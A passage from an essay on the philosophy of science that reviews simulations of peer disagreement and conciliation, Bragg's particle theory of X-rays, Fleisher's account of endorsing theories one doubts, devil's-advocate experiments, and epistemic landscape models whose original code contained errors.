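All of Douven's scientists collect the same kind of measurement whatever they believe, so his simulation can't show how disagreement affects the choice of research. Justin and colleagues therefore built a bandit model like Zollman's, in which one method succeeds 50.1 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. In each round, the scientists each run 1,000 tests, see everyone's results, and then tell one another how good they think each method is.

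They can respond to one another's opinions in three ways:

- **Steadfast** scientists ignore the opinions. They still learn from their colleagues' data, so they disagree only because they started with different opinions.
- Scientists who practice **belief conciliation** replace their estimate of each method with the group's average. They hold the new estimate as firmly as they held the old one.
- Scientists who practice **resilience conciliation** keep their estimates but hold them less firmly. Suppose a scientist's estimate of 0.500 rests on a tally of 2,000 tests, and her two colleagues' estimates are 0.510 and 0.495. The differences add up to 0.015. The simulation multiplies this by 10,000 and subtracts the result, 150, from her tally. Her estimate is still 0.500, but it now rests on 1,850 tests, so new results will move it a little more.

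There are also three rules for choosing what to test. Under the first, a scientist always tests the method she thinks is better. The second adds a 0.5 percent chance each round that she tests the other method instead. Under the third, which the authors call rational inertia, she stays with her current method until the other has looked better for ten rounds.

Justin and colleagues ran every combination for groups of 3 to 12 scientists, 1,000 times each, with 10,000 rounds per run. They counted a run as a success if the whole group ended up choosing the better method.

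When each scientist tested the method she favored, steadfast groups succeeded significantly more often than either kind of conciliator. Suppose three scientists think the better method's advantage is 0.004, −0.001 and −0.006 (the numbers are invented). The average is −0.001, so if they conciliate, they all test the worse method in the next round and learn nothing new about the better one. If they stand firm, the first scientist keeps testing the better method and the others see her results. Resilience conciliation has a similar effect, but more slowly. Scientists who hold their opinions loosely all move quickly toward the latest data, which brings their opinions together.

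Steadfast and conciliating groups did equally well when scientists had a 0.5 percent chance each round of testing the method they didn't prefer. Even at that rate, ten scientists who all prefer the worse method will run about 500 experiments on the better one over 10,000 rounds, or half a million tests. That many tests would typically put their estimate within about 0.0007 of the truth, which is less than the 0.001 difference between the two methods. So the group usually finds its mistake, although most groups still failed occasionally. Justin and colleagues chose such a small chance so that the problem wouldn't become too easy for everyone.

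Inertia helped both kinds of group, but with a ten-round wait the steadfast groups still did best. When Justin and colleagues raised the wait to 50 rounds, groups of ten conciliators succeeded 93.1 percent of the time and groups of ten steadfast scientists 95.7 percent. With 1,000 runs each, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in a hundred comparisons, so some advantage probably remains. The advantage shrinks further with longer waits.

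Inertia works because scientists choose their first method before they hear anyone's opinion, so even conciliators usually start divided. If five of the ten start on the better method, a ten-round wait guarantees at least 50,000 tests of it, and a 50-round wait guarantees at least 250,000. By then the group has much better evidence, so it matters less that everyone has the same opinion.

Justin and colleagues say their results fit the independence thesis, the idea that rational individuals can form irrational groups, and confirm De Cruz and De Smedt's view that steadfast scientists are less likely to fall for misleading evidence. But the conciliators revised their beliefs in the same way throughout the simulations and did badly only under some rules for choosing what to test. A group can therefore avoid most of the harm by changing what its members test, even if they all conciliate. In the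 Flores dispute, this would mean that skeptics could have lowered their confidence without harming the field, as long as somebody kept comparing the bones with those of patients.

The simulation leaves out the main reason for conciliating, which is that a peer's disagreement may reveal one's own mistake. Its scientists all have the same data and never make mistakes in reasoning, so they can learn nothing from a colleague's opinion except the random opinion that colleague started with. Conciliating therefore has a disadvantage in this model and almost no possible benefit, so we can't use the model to judge whether conciliating is worthwhile overall.

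Conciliation probably does less harm in most fields than these results suggest. Justin and colleagues set the two methods' success rates at 50.1 and 50 percent, and Rosenstock and colleagues had found that the benefits of limiting communication in a similar model disappear when the difference is larger. If the same is true here, conciliation would do little harm in a field where one method is clearly better.

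The paper also warns that exploring isn't always practical. A physicist may need enormously expensive equipment to try another approach, and a doctor may not be allowed to give patients a drug she thinks is much worse. In such fields, what researchers work on may depend so closely on what they believe that standing firm has more value.

### When colleagues have seen different evidence

Opinions are much more useful when colleagues have evidence that one lacks. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulate this with the dispute between phlogiston and oxygen. Their simplified versions of the two theories predict that a burning substance takes up the same amount of gas on average, but the phlogiston theory predicts that the substance gets lighter and the oxygen theory predicts that it gets heavier.

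In one experiment the substance gets heavier. Eight simulated scientists pay attention only to the gas and eight only to the mass. Each scientist assigns a probability to each of the two theories and estimates what would be true if that theory were correct. The scientists can share these estimates or how strongly they support each theory.

When the scientists shared only estimates, the mass observers came to favor oxygen and the gas observers came to favor phlogiston. The gas observers probably went wrong because, in this setup, both theories predict the right amount of gas but the phlogiston theory predicts it slightly more precisely, so ordinary readings slightly favor it. When the scientists also shared their support for the theories, both groups came to favor oxygen, and the mass observers' support for it hardly changed. In each round the gas observers' support moved only about 0.1 percent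 of the way toward the mass observers' support, but this was enough because the mass observers had such strong evidence.

In a second experiment, all 24 scientists first saw evidence for phlogiston, and then the substance began to gain mass. After that, four scientists continued to see everything clearly, while the other 20 got only weak evidence about gas and mass. The 20 came to accept the oxygen theory when the group shared its support for the theories. When it didn't, they had not fully accepted the oxygen theory by the end of the simulation, 520 rounds after the change.

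Hearing only estimates made them slower to accept oxygen than hearing nothing. A likely reason is that the four well-informed scientists also passed on corrected estimates of what would happen if phlogiston were real. These corrections made the phlogiston theory fit the new observations better, so the others saw less reason to give it up.

This looks like a strong argument for conciliation, because the misled scientists did better by moving toward their colleagues' opinions. It doesn't contradict Justin and colleagues, whose scientists already had all the data. In Hallgren and colleagues' simulation, a colleague's support for a theory summarizes observations a scientist hasn't made. Sharing the observations might work just as well, but scientists often can't share all of them. A doctor who has examined hundreds of people with microcephaly, for example, can't easily put everything she has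 learned into a paper.

The simulation also can't show the harm that conciliation does, because its scientists don't choose their own experiments. The mass observers keep observing mass whatever anyone thinks. In a real field, scientists who had given up on the oxygen theory might stop weighing things. Hallgren and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and that they supplied both theories in advance, so the simulated scientists didn't have to invent one. They don't claim to have established that keeping rival theories in mind improves scientific discovery.

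Together, the two simulations suggest that scientists should listen to one another's opinions but not let those opinions decide what everyone works on. Neither tests this combination among scientists who have different evidence and also choose their own experiments.

### Whether scientists who hold fast are rational

Cocchiaro and Trpin ask whether scientists such as Giesecke and Ferguson, who disagreed about COVID-19, can avoid the requirement to conciliate. They consider several ways to avoid it and reject them.

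One objection is that evidence in science often supports more than one reasonable conclusion. In 1975 a group led by P. B. Price claimed to have found a magnetic monopole, a particle with only a north or a south pole, and Luis Alvarez and others at Berkeley rejected the claim. Sociologists who studied the controversy concluded that the data fitted both views equally well. Cocchiaro and Trpin reply, much as Christensen did about his two meteorologists, that even if both sides were reasonable, at least one of them was wrong.

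Another response to disagreement is to decide that the colleague must be less competent than one had thought. Cocchiaro and Trpin object that this would let people dismiss anyone. A mathematics undergraduate could use it to reject the opinion of two professors with Fields Medals, the highest honor in the subject.

They find good reasons for both responses and offer no formula for choosing between them, but they describe circumstances that favor one or the other. The prospect of more evidence favors standing firm, as in their example of the two teams studying a rare disease. If two people using the same method on the same data get different answers to a simple factual question, they should usually conciliate. In an emergency, either response could be reasonable, depending on the evidence and how much harm a wrong action would do.

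Cocchiaro and Trpin also discuss scientists who disagree about how much the Earth will warm. These scientists often use different methods, and conciliating would reduce the benefits of that variety. In a debate over mRNA vaccines, some researchers emphasized how well the vaccines protect people, and others emphasized that vaccinated people may take more risks. Cocchiaro and Trpin think conciliation makes more sense there, because the two groups were describing different parts of the same problem. They conclude that Giesecke and Ferguson may well have been rational to stand firm.

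As with the two medical teams, Cocchiaro and Trpin's conclusion is more convincing about the scientists' work than about their beliefs. In 2008, someone who believed the Flores fossils belonged to a new species had good reason to dig for older ones, but fossils that might turn up later were no reason to be confident yet. Trpin also co-wrote *The Mix Matters*, and he and Cocchiaro acknowledge in a footnote that the rules scientists follow in choosing their work seem to matter too.

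A scientist who is right to keep her confidence still has to decide how to treat the people she disagrees with. In the lecture slides *Scientific Disagreements*, Šešelja (2026) argues for what she calls epistemic toleration. A scientist who thinks her opponents are wrong should still consider whether their position might be reasonable, take it seriously as a challenge to her own, and keep discussing it with them. The scientist shouldn't publicly dismiss their work as hopeless or count it against them in funding decisions. Šešelja's example is continental drift, which many North American geologists ridiculed and researchers then largely abandoned for about 30 years.

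An expert may find it hard to tell when her opponents deserve toleration, because she has already concluded that they are wrong. Šešelja suggests looking at signs that don't depend on who is right, such as how long the debate has lasted, how many experts are on each side and how well qualified they are. These signs can mislead, since a field can argue for a long time about a bad idea. But tolerating a view requires much less than believing it. Supporters of the new species on Flores could think it unlikely that LB1 was a modern human with cretinism, as long as they took the suggestion seriously enough to measure the feet.

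## Bragg's theory of X-rays: defending a theory one does not believe

Between 1907 and 1912 the physicist William H. Bragg published papers and letters arguing that X-rays consist of particles. Most physicists disagreed, and a private letter suggests that Bragg also had doubts. Philosophers have used the case to ask whether a scientist may defend a theory without believing it. If so, a field can have committed dissenters without anyone being more confident than the evidence allows.

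### Neutral pairs

Physicists did not yet know whether X-rays and the gamma rays that radioactive substances give off were particles or waves. X-rays affect photographic plates as light does, which suggested waves, but they sometimes act on other materials as particles would. The leading theory treated the rays as pulses in the aether, a medium that physicists then thought carried light. Bragg proposed that both kinds of ray consisted of "neutral pairs", each a positive alpha particle bound to a negative beta particle.

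In 1907 Bragg wrote that neutral pairs could account for all the known properties of gamma rays. In a 1908 letter to *Nature* he claimed experimental proof that gamma rays were material, and thought the proof "almost surely" applied to X-rays too. But Charles Barkla had already published X-ray scattering experiments that supported the pulse theory, and the two men argued in a long series of letters to the journal. Barkla then found new secondary X-rays that Bragg's theory couldn't explain. Physicists also ruled out the alpha particle as the positive half of the pair, so Bragg had to suppose that some unknown particle took its place.

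In 1910 Bragg wrote to the German physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that somebody would eventually reconcile the particle and wave theories. He had suggested the neutral pair, he said, "but I do not wish to press this unduly or be dogmatic about it". He thought only that it was the best model available. In 1912 an experiment showed that crystals diffract X-rays, which ruled out Bragg's particles. Physicists now regard X-rays and gamma rays as forms of light, which behaves like both waves and particles. Bragg won a Nobel Prize in 1915 for using X-rays to study crystals, and Barkla won one in 1917.

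Dang and Bright, in *Scientific Conclusions Need Not Be Accurate, Justified, or Believed by their Authors*, conclude that Bragg did nothing wrong by defending a theory that was false, that the evidence as a whole did not support, and that he did not believe. They make a good case that the theory was false and lacked overall support. The evidence that he didn't believe it is weaker, because he wrote the letter two years after his boldest claims, and someone who calls a theory the best available model may still think it more likely than any rival. But the letter shows that Bragg was much less certain in private than in print.

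### Whether authors must believe what they publish

Dang and Bright's argument covers claims that scientists address to other scientists, for example in papers and conference talks. It doesn't cover advice to governments, which they think should meet a different standard. Philosophers have variously proposed that a person should assert only what is true, only what she knows, only what she has good reason to believe, or only what she believes. Dang and Bright argue that science could not work if scientists followed any of these rules when they publish.

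Bragg and Barkla produced their X-rays in different ways. Bragg's had higher energy, which made particle-like behavior easier to see, while Barkla's had lower energy and behaved more like waves. Their theories conflicted, so at most one could be right, and both turned out to be wrong. According to Dang and Bright, only the conflict between the two men's results led physicists to discover that the way X-rays are produced affects their energy. A rule against publishing falsehoods would have stopped at least one of the men from publishing his theory.

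The other two rules fail because scientists know how often science goes wrong. Most past theories turned out to be false, and many recent findings in psychology and cancer research have failed to replicate. On a hard question, this record can outweigh the evidence in any single paper. To follow a rule of publishing only what they believe, scientists who know the record would then have to think of themselves as exceptions. Dang and Bright object that "absurd arrogance should not be a prerequisite for inquiry".

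Dang and Bright suggest that an author should instead ask what she would be justified in believing if her only evidence were her own properly conducted study and the literature her field expects her to check. This rule works well for a surprising new result. Bragg might not have passed, though, because he was answering Barkla's letters in *Nature* and could hardly have left Barkla's experiments out of the literature he was expected to check. The rule may therefore be stricter than Dang and Bright intend for someone who goes on defending a theory after others have replied to it.

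One objection is that the scientist could claim less. She could write that her data suggest a conclusion worth testing further, which would be true and something she could believe. Dang and Bright accept this, but say that they care about how a community takes up a claim, not about its wording. However, if hedged wording works as well, they have shown only that scientists may propose theories they don't believe, not that scientists may present such theories as established. Bragg could have told the readers of *Nature* in 1908 what he told Sommerfeld in 1910. To justify firm advocacy, one would have to show that it achieves something a cautious suggestion doesn't.

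### Belief and acceptance

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that scientists can accept a theory without believing all of it. To him, accepting a theory means believing that it is right about everything people can observe and committing to work with it. A physicist in 1907 could have accepted neutral pairs in this sense while having no opinion on whether they existed, but not after 1912, because the theory was wrong about what X-rays do when they pass through a crystal.

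L. Jonathan Cohen treated belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance as a policy of using it as a premise. Nobody can simply decide to feel that X-rays are particles, but a physicist can decide to reason from that assumption and see where it leads. A defense lawyer does something similar when she thinks her client is guilty but builds her case on his innocence.

Catherine Elgin applies Cohen's distinction to disagreement between peers. She thinks it makes no sense to debate whether a person should suspend a belief, because people can't choose their beliefs. According to *Elgin's Community-Oriented Steadfastness*, a paper defending her view, she compares this to debating whether she should be less than six feet tall. She thinks the useful question is what to accept. She imagines a paleontologist, Jack, who stops accepting any claim on which his peers disagree, and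 so loses many of the premises he used in his work. If all his colleagues did the same, the field would have very little left to reason from.

A belief is at fault when the evidence doesn't support it, whereas a policy of accepting a claim is at fault when it gets in the way of finding things out. Elgin therefore limits the cases in which a researcher may continue to accept a claim that peers reject. The people who disagree must be experts, the evidence must be unclear, and the researcher must stay open to evidence against the claim. Elgin allows researchers to stand firm in these cases but doesn't require it.

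Elgin's argument about choice seems too quick to me, since we criticize many attitudes that people don't choose. A juror who can't help thinking a defendant is guilty because of his accent still believes it for a bad reason. So it makes sense to ask how confident Bragg should have been, but Elgin is right that the answer wouldn't settle which assumptions he should have worked from in the laboratory.

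Elgin's conditions don't cover every useful dissenter. By 1910 the evidence about X-rays favored Barkla, so it wasn't clear that her conditions still permitted Bragg to stand firm. An account of dissent also needs to cover the researcher who agrees with her colleagues that her theory is probably wrong.

### Fleisher's endorsement

Fleisher describes such a person in *Rational Endorsement*. Ellie is an entomologist who studies the Madagascan sunset moth. Most of her colleagues think the moth's colors warn predators that it is poisonous. A new hypothesis is that moths use the colors to signal to one another, but nobody has done the behavioral studies yet. Ellie thinks the warning theory is more likely, but she works on the signaling theory because hardly anyone else does, and over time she becomes its advocate. She defends it in print and sometimes asserts that it is true, but outside work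 she admits that she doesn't believe it.

Fleisher calls Ellie's attitude endorsement, which he treats as a kind of acceptance. He describes a person who endorses a theory as follows:

1. She is ready to assert the theory.
2. She thinks she has an obligation to defend it.
3. She uses it as a premise in further reasoning.
4. She plans her research partly around it.
5. She stays committed to it when contrary evidence appears.
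6. She doesn't know that it is false.
7. She aims to promote healthy inquiry by endorsing it.

Fleisher later said that these features are typical of endorsement, not strict requirements. They also apply only within a field of research, so Ellie can argue for signaling at a conference and sensibly bet against it afterward. They don't apply to advice on public policy, where he thinks people should rely on their beliefs and credences.

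The sixth condition rules out theories that researchers know to be false, such as the claim that humans aren't changing the climate. It is harder to apply in a dispute where one side thinks it knows the answer. Most chemists in 1800 would probably have said they knew there was no phlogiston, and by their judgment the condition would have ruled out Priestley's endorsement of the phlogiston theory.

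Ellie has two kinds of reason for what she does. An intrinsic reason bears on whether the theory is true. An experiment in which moths responded to one another's wing patterns would provide one. An extrinsic reason, which Fleisher now calls an inquisitive reason, shows that working on the theory would help people find the truth, whether or not the theory is true. For example, the theory may be easy to test, or Ellie may already have the equipment. Fleisher thinks people should base belief only on intrinsic reasons, but endorsement on both kinds.

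An extrinsic reason has to help inquiry in a way that meets the standards of the field, so not everything that helps research counts. Suppose the laboratory that studies one of the theories is near a good sandwich shop, and Ellie thinks better when she isn't hungry. Choosing the theory for the sandwiches might improve her research slightly, but it seems a silly reason to endorse it. Fleisher compares this with a chess player who moves a rook to show an intimidating tattoo on his arm. This may help him win, but it isn't a chess reason for the move.

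Fleisher seems to forget this restriction in another example, from the philosopher Roderick Firth. An atheist scientist can get a grant from a religious organization only if he believes in God, and the money would let him discover many truths. Fleisher agrees that the scientist shouldn't believe in God for that reason, but says it might be rational for him to endorse theism. But a grant looks much more like a sandwich than like a reason a field of inquiry would recognize. Endorsing theism also wouldn't meet the organization's requirement of belief, so the scientist would have to mislead the organization.

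### An example with a credence of 0.2

Fleisher uses decision theory to say when a person should endorse a theory. She should choose the one with the highest expected value, which is

EV(a) = Σ P(S | a) · u(a, S)

Here S is a way the world might be, P(S | a) is its probability if she endorses theory a, and u(a, S) is the value of endorsing a in that case. The formula is standard, but Fleisher adds five requirements on the values:

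- **Truth:** endorsing a theory is worth at least as much if it is true as if it is false.
- **Information:** a more informative theory is worth at least as much as a vaguer one, unless it contradicts itself.
- **Contradiction:** no theory is worth less than a contradiction.
- **Marginal contribution:** the value rises in proportion to the difference that one more researcher makes to the project's chance of success.
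- **Inertia:** the value of endorsing a theory becomes much higher once a person has endorsed it.

Fleisher takes the fourth requirement from Strevens, who showed that rewarding people for their marginal contributions distributes them better across projects. Strevens's scientists want credit, whereas Fleisher's researcher values being useful to inquiry.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Ellie has a credence of 0.8 in the warning theory and 0.2 in the signaling theory. Many people work on the warning theory, so if it is true, she would raise the chance that the field establishes it by only 0.2 percentage points. If the signaling theory is true, she would raise the chance that the field establishes it by 4 points. Suppose also that each 0.1 points is worth one unit of value and that endorsing a false theory is worth nothing.

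| | Warning theory | Signaling theory |
|---|---|---|
| Ellie's credence | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Value if the theory is true | 2 | 40 |
| Value if the theory is false | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value | 1.6 | 8 |

She should endorse the signaling theory, although she thinks it is only a quarter as likely to be true as the alternative. With these numbers, she should endorse it as long as her credence in it is above about 0.05.

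The table gives each contribution on the assumption that the theory is true. But Fleisher introduces marginal contribution as a rise in a project's overall chance of success, which already allows for the possibility that the theory is false. Multiplying that rise by Ellie's credence would count this possibility twice and make unpopular theories look worse than they are.

Inertia can keep her working on a theory after evidence turns against it. Suppose a new study lowers her credence in the signaling theory to 0.03. If she hadn't started work yet, the expected value would be 1.2 for the signaling theory and 1.94 for the warning theory, so she would choose the warning theory. But if endorsing the signaling theory had doubled its value for her, from 40 to 80, its expected value would be 2.4 and she would stay with it.

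Some inertia is reasonable, because Ellie has built equipment and learned techniques, and the new study may be misleading. But Fleisher doesn't say how large the increase should be. If it were tenfold, she would stay until her credence fell below about 0.005, and by then she might have spent twenty years on a theory that hardly any evidence supported. Her skills and half-finished experiments already raise her marginal contribution, so they can't also justify a separate bonus. I think the bonus is reasonable only if it has a limit, such as the time needed to run the experiments that made the theory worth trying.

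### Conciliating in belief and dissenting in work

Endorsement allows a researcher to move her credence toward her peers' without giving up her project. Suppose Ellie began with a credence of 0.3 in signaling and an equally good colleague had 0.1. If they average their credences, both end at 0.2, and according to the table, Ellie should still work on signaling.

Fleisher's *How to Endorse Conciliationism* uses this to answer an objection to conciliation. Connie is an epistemologist who advocates conciliation, but many of her peers reject it. By her own theory she should become less confident in it, and her credence falls below 0.5. Critics conclude that she has to give the theory up. Fleisher replies that this follows only if being committed to a theory means believing it. Connie can lower her credence and still endorse conciliation, which gives her time to find out whether the objections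 to it can be answered.

It is harder to conciliate without changing one's work when colleagues also disagree about whether the work is useful. Suppose Ellie thinks that endorsing the signaling theory would be worth 40 if it is true, and a colleague thinks it would be worth only 4 because nobody can observe the moths' behavior well enough. If they average the two estimates, the value is 22 and the expected value is 4.4, so Ellie should still work on signaling. But if nine colleagues say 4 and she gives everyone's estimate equal weight, the value is 7.6 and the expected value is 1.52, just below the 1.6 for the warning theory. A dissenter whose colleagues think her theory is false can often agree with them and carry on, but if they also think that nothing would come of the work, she needs a reason to trust her own judgment of its promise.

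Kitcher doubted that separating belief from pursuit was enough, because a scientist who wants true beliefs only for herself still has reason to pursue the likelier theory. He thought a scientist who wants the community to reach the truth should accept in advance that she may sometimes have to "pursue (or even believe)" an inferior theory.

Ellie shows that the second part of this isn't necessary, since she pursues the inferior theory without believing it. But she wants the community to reach the truth, so she doesn't refute Kitcher's answer. Kitcher dismissed the idea that this aim is part of a scientist's own rationality as mere redefinition, and Fleisher thinks he was wrong to do so. Fleisher argues that his own theory explains why good researchers behave as Ellie does, and doesn't merely stipulate that they should consider the community. Some of this dispute is about the word "rational",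 since both men would approve of Ellie's choice. Fleisher's version has the advantage that it doesn't require us to think of her as sacrificing her standards as a thinker.

Zach Barnett proposes a different attitude for researchers, inclination, which is how a question looks to someone when she sets aside what other people think. Ellie might be inclined toward signaling after studying the wings herself, but still have a credence of 0.2 in it once she takes her colleagues' views into account. Barnett worries that endorsement mixes a person's own view with everyone else's, which would make a poll of researchers less informative. Fleisher, in *A Defense of Endorsement*, replies that Ellie can report her inclination in a poll and still endorse a different theory. He treats an inclination as one reason for endorsing a theory, because people work harder on ideas that seem right to them.

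Michele Palmira describes hypothesizing as being inclined toward one answer to a question while still investigating it. Sanford Goldberg proposed speculation, in which a person thinks a claim is more likely than its denial but doesn't think the evidence is good enough for belief. He combined speculation with championing the claim in debate. Speculation fits many researchers, but Ellie couldn't speculate that the colors are signals, because she thinks they probably aren't.

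### Working for years on something probably false

Ellie is invented, and the real cases are less clear. Fleisher, in *Endorsement and Assertion*, gives the example of Greger Larson, an evolutionary biologist at Oxford who argues that people domesticated dogs twice. Larson and his colleagues asserted this in print, and he went on defending it. When a journalist asked how confident he was, he said that "if I was being bold" he would give it 7 out of 10. Larson asserted more than he was sure of, but he still thought the theory was more likely true than false.

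Fleisher also praises Barry Marshall and Robin Warren for pursuing the bacterial theory of ulcers when the evidence suggested it was false. That is doubtful for 1984, when they had found the bacteria in every patient with a duodenal ulcer. It also isn't evidence that either of them privately thought the theory was unlikely. Bragg defended his theory for five years, but nobody knows how likely he thought it was.

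People do work for years on things that will probably fail. Chemists at drug companies know that most of their compounds will never reach patients, but their employers pay them either way, and their colleagues don't think they are foolish for trying. A dissenter may face both poor funding and ridicule. Fleisher's answer is that motivation is itself a reason for choosing what to endorse, so researchers should choose theories they find exciting or have developed themselves. This advice would probably help, but it also means that people who choose an unpopular theory will often be fond of it, and they may find it hard to defend the theory for ten years without coming to believe it.

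Christensen suggested that a field of opinionated inquirers might discover more because belief motivates them. If he is right, a field that relied on people like Ellie would have fewer dissenters than it needs. It could make up for this by paying people to work on unpopular theories, as drug companies do, instead of encouraging them to be overconfident.

### Is such advocacy insincere?

Elizabeth Jackson objects that endorsement is a spineless commitment. A philosopher might declare at a conference that a theory is correct and then admit over drinks that she is only 40 percent confident in it. Jackson thinks people should have deeper commitments, for example about whether God exists or whether factory farming is wrong. Fleisher replies that his theory still allows people to believe things they have good grounds for. He thinks he knows that factory farming is wrong, because he can see that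 the animals suffer, and he thinks bias explains much of the disagreement. Abstract theories lack this kind of support, and he argues that endorsing them takes more courage than believing them, because a believer who meets strong contrary evidence must either give up or become irrational, while an endorser can continue.

A more serious worry is that Ellie deceives people. When someone asserts a claim, her listeners normally assume that she believes it. Fleisher answers that researchers make two kinds of assertion, advocacy and reports of evidence. Gerry, an invented biologist, claims that if fossil DNA gives a certain result, then people domesticated dogs twice. She reports that she ran the test and got this result, and she concludes that people domesticated dogs twice. Her first claim and her conclusion are advocacy, which her colleagues will expect to argue about. Her colleagues will rely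 on her report of the test result, so it must meet a much higher standard.

Fleisher thinks sincerity means not intending to deceive, which doesn't always require belief. If I tell you to go home while secretly wanting you to stay, I am insincere, even if I believe you will go. Similarly, he says, an advocate is sincere if she endorses the theory and her listeners understand that this is all she is claiming.

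This is a good defense when the listeners understand it, but I am not sure they usually do. When Bragg wrote to *Nature* that experiments had proved gamma rays to be material, his readers may well have assumed he believed it. Fleisher accepts that people will sometimes be confused, especially when a claim reaches an audience the speaker didn't have in mind. He thinks researchers should help outsiders understand how debate within a field works, and that the benefits of vigorous debate are worth some confusion.

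Other critics worry that publishing claims without believing them would make bad academic incentives worse. Fleisher replies that requiring belief might do more harm, because researchers who need publications would have a motive to talk themselves into their conclusions. Both effects seem possible, and neither side offers evidence about which is larger. As a simple precaution, Ellie could state her credence in the paper. This would do her little harm if her colleagues already read her claims as advocacy, and it would correct a false impression if they don't.

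### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

But stating her credence might make Ellie less useful. Experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth suggest that appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the majority works less well than having someone who really disagrees.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants considered how much compensation someone should receive. Each participant learned that two others shared her preference for a low amount. In one version a further person, B, agreed with them. In the other two, B argued for a high amount, either because this was B's real opinion or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were the same in both cases because the experimenters had written them in advance. Afterward each participant listed her thoughts about the case, and the researchers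 counted them and noted which were her own and which repeated someone else's.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in their earlier comparison the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. In the new study they measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced, and varied whether people knew what the devil's advocate really thought. Real dissent again worked better. They suggest that people who have listened to a devil's advocate may feel they have considered the alternatives and so become even surer of their first opinion. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues similarly found in 2002 that real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that confirmed their views.

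Devil's advocates may still have some value. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex planning task and compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates two opposing plans. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer. Both methods use arranged dissent, so we can't infer from this study how either compares with real dissent.

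*Elgin's Community-Oriented Steadfastness* uses the results of Nemeth and of Schulz-Hardt to argue that a group needs members who accept an idea, not just entertain it. The compensation experiment doesn't support so strong a claim. B's arguments were the same whether or not B supposedly believed them, and there was no real B whose beliefs could matter. The experiment therefore tested how listeners are affected by what they think of a dissenter's sincerity.

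This is awkward for Fleisher. If Ellie's colleagues know that she gives her theory a credence of 0.2, they may treat her as they would a devil's advocate. If they think she believes it, she may stimulate their thinking more, but then they have a false impression of her, and Fleisher defends her sincerity by saying that they don't.

Ellie differs from a devil's advocate in ways that may matter to her colleagues. Nobody assigned her the theory, and she has spent years on it. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that you can't argue with someone who is pretending. But Ellie's colleagues can argue with her about whether the theory is worth the effort, and they might persuade her to stop. None of these experiments included a dissenter who openly doubts her view but has good reasons for working on it, so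 we don't know how a group would respond to one.

The experiments also measure only how people think after hearing an argument. Ellie can give her colleagues observations of moths, which they can use whatever they think of her motives. Barkla likewise had reason to take Bragg seriously whether or not Bragg believed in neutral pairs, because Bragg had measured large energy transfers that the pulse theory could not easily explain.

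## Researchers who avoid the paths others have taken: models of science as search

Ellie, the moth researcher, and Kitcher's chemists chose between two theories that their colleagues already knew. Often nobody has a list of the possible approaches to a problem, and scientists learn what an approach is worth only by trying it. Some philosophers model this kind of research as a search across a landscape whose hills the searchers can't see from a distance. In early results, searchers who avoided ground that others had covered did better, but most of their advantage came from programming errors.

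### Two hidden hills

Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) introduced the model in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*. Their landscape represents one research topic, about broad enough for a specialist conference, such as how young children understand pretend play. Each point on it is an approach, which combines a question, instruments, a way of analyzing data and background theories. The height of a point is the significance of what a scientist would discover with that approach. Similar approaches lie next to each other.

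The landscape is a grid of 101 by 101 patches that wraps around at the edges. About four-fifths of it is flat and worthless, and the rest forms two hills. Scientists start at random places on the flat ground. When a scientist visits a patch, she learns exactly how significant it is.

Weisberg and Muldoon compared three kinds of scientist. Controls ignore everyone else:

1. Step forward one patch.
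2. If the new patch is better than the last one, continue in the same direction.
3. If it is equally good, take a step in a random direction with a probability of 2 percent.
4. If it is worse, step back and choose a new direction at random.

Followers prefer ground that others have covered:

1. Look at the eight surrounding patches.
2. If anyone has visited a patch that is better than the current one, move there.
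3. If others have visited some of the patches but none of those is better, move to an unvisited patch, or stop if there isn't one.
4. If nobody has visited any of them, choose one at random.

Mavericks prefer new ground:

1. Compare the current patch with the previous one.
2. If it is at least as good, move to a neighboring patch that nobody has visited.
3. If others have visited all the neighboring patches, move to a better one, or stop if none is better.
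4. If the current patch is worse than the previous one, go back and choose a new direction at random.

The mavericks did far better than the others. Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99 percent of runs, in 80 rounds on average. Ten controls found both in 95 percent of runs but needed about 6,000 rounds. Ten followers never found both, and 200 followers found both in only 12 percent of runs.

Weisberg and Muldoon also measured how much of the two hills each community explored. In 200 rounds, 400 mavericks visited 90 percent of the significant patches, while 400 followers visited only 17 percent in 1,000 rounds. Adding ten mavericks to 100 followers raised coverage from 7 to 15 percent, and adding ten to 400 followers raised it from 17 to 28 percent. Because the gain was larger when there were more followers, they concluded that mavericks also helped followers get unstuck.

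They recommended a community of many followers and a few mavericks, even though communities made up entirely of mavericks did best in the simulations. The recommendation depends on a further assumption that maverick research takes more resources, since mavericks can't borrow as many techniques and tools from colleagues. That is plausible, but the simulations don't account for the resources research takes.

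### The errors in the code

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, first noticed that the controls were suspiciously slow. Ten scientists who wandered at random on flat ground and climbed whenever they reached a hill found both peaks in 249 steps on average, about 24 times faster than the controls. The controls were slow because the original code made them stand still 98 percent of the time on flat ground, although the published rule has them walk forward in every round.

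Followers were supposed to move to a visited patch if it was better than their own, but the program also moved them to patches that were equally good. On flat ground, a follower who took one step would go back to the patch she had just left, because it was as good as her current one, and then move between the two forever.

Alexander and colleagues corrected both errors and reran the comparison. They also added a rule based on how flocks of birds and schools of fish move. In the "repulsing" version, a scientist turns away from any colleague close in front of her and otherwise continues in the same direction. In each round she spends on a hill, she also has a 1.5 percent chance of guessing the way to the top.

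| | Both peaks found by 10 scientists, original | Both peaks found by 10 scientists, corrected | Average steps to both peaks with 100 scientists, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 100% | 42 |
| Followers | 0% | 79% | 52 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 75% | 54 |
| Repulsing swarm | not tested | 100% | 41 |

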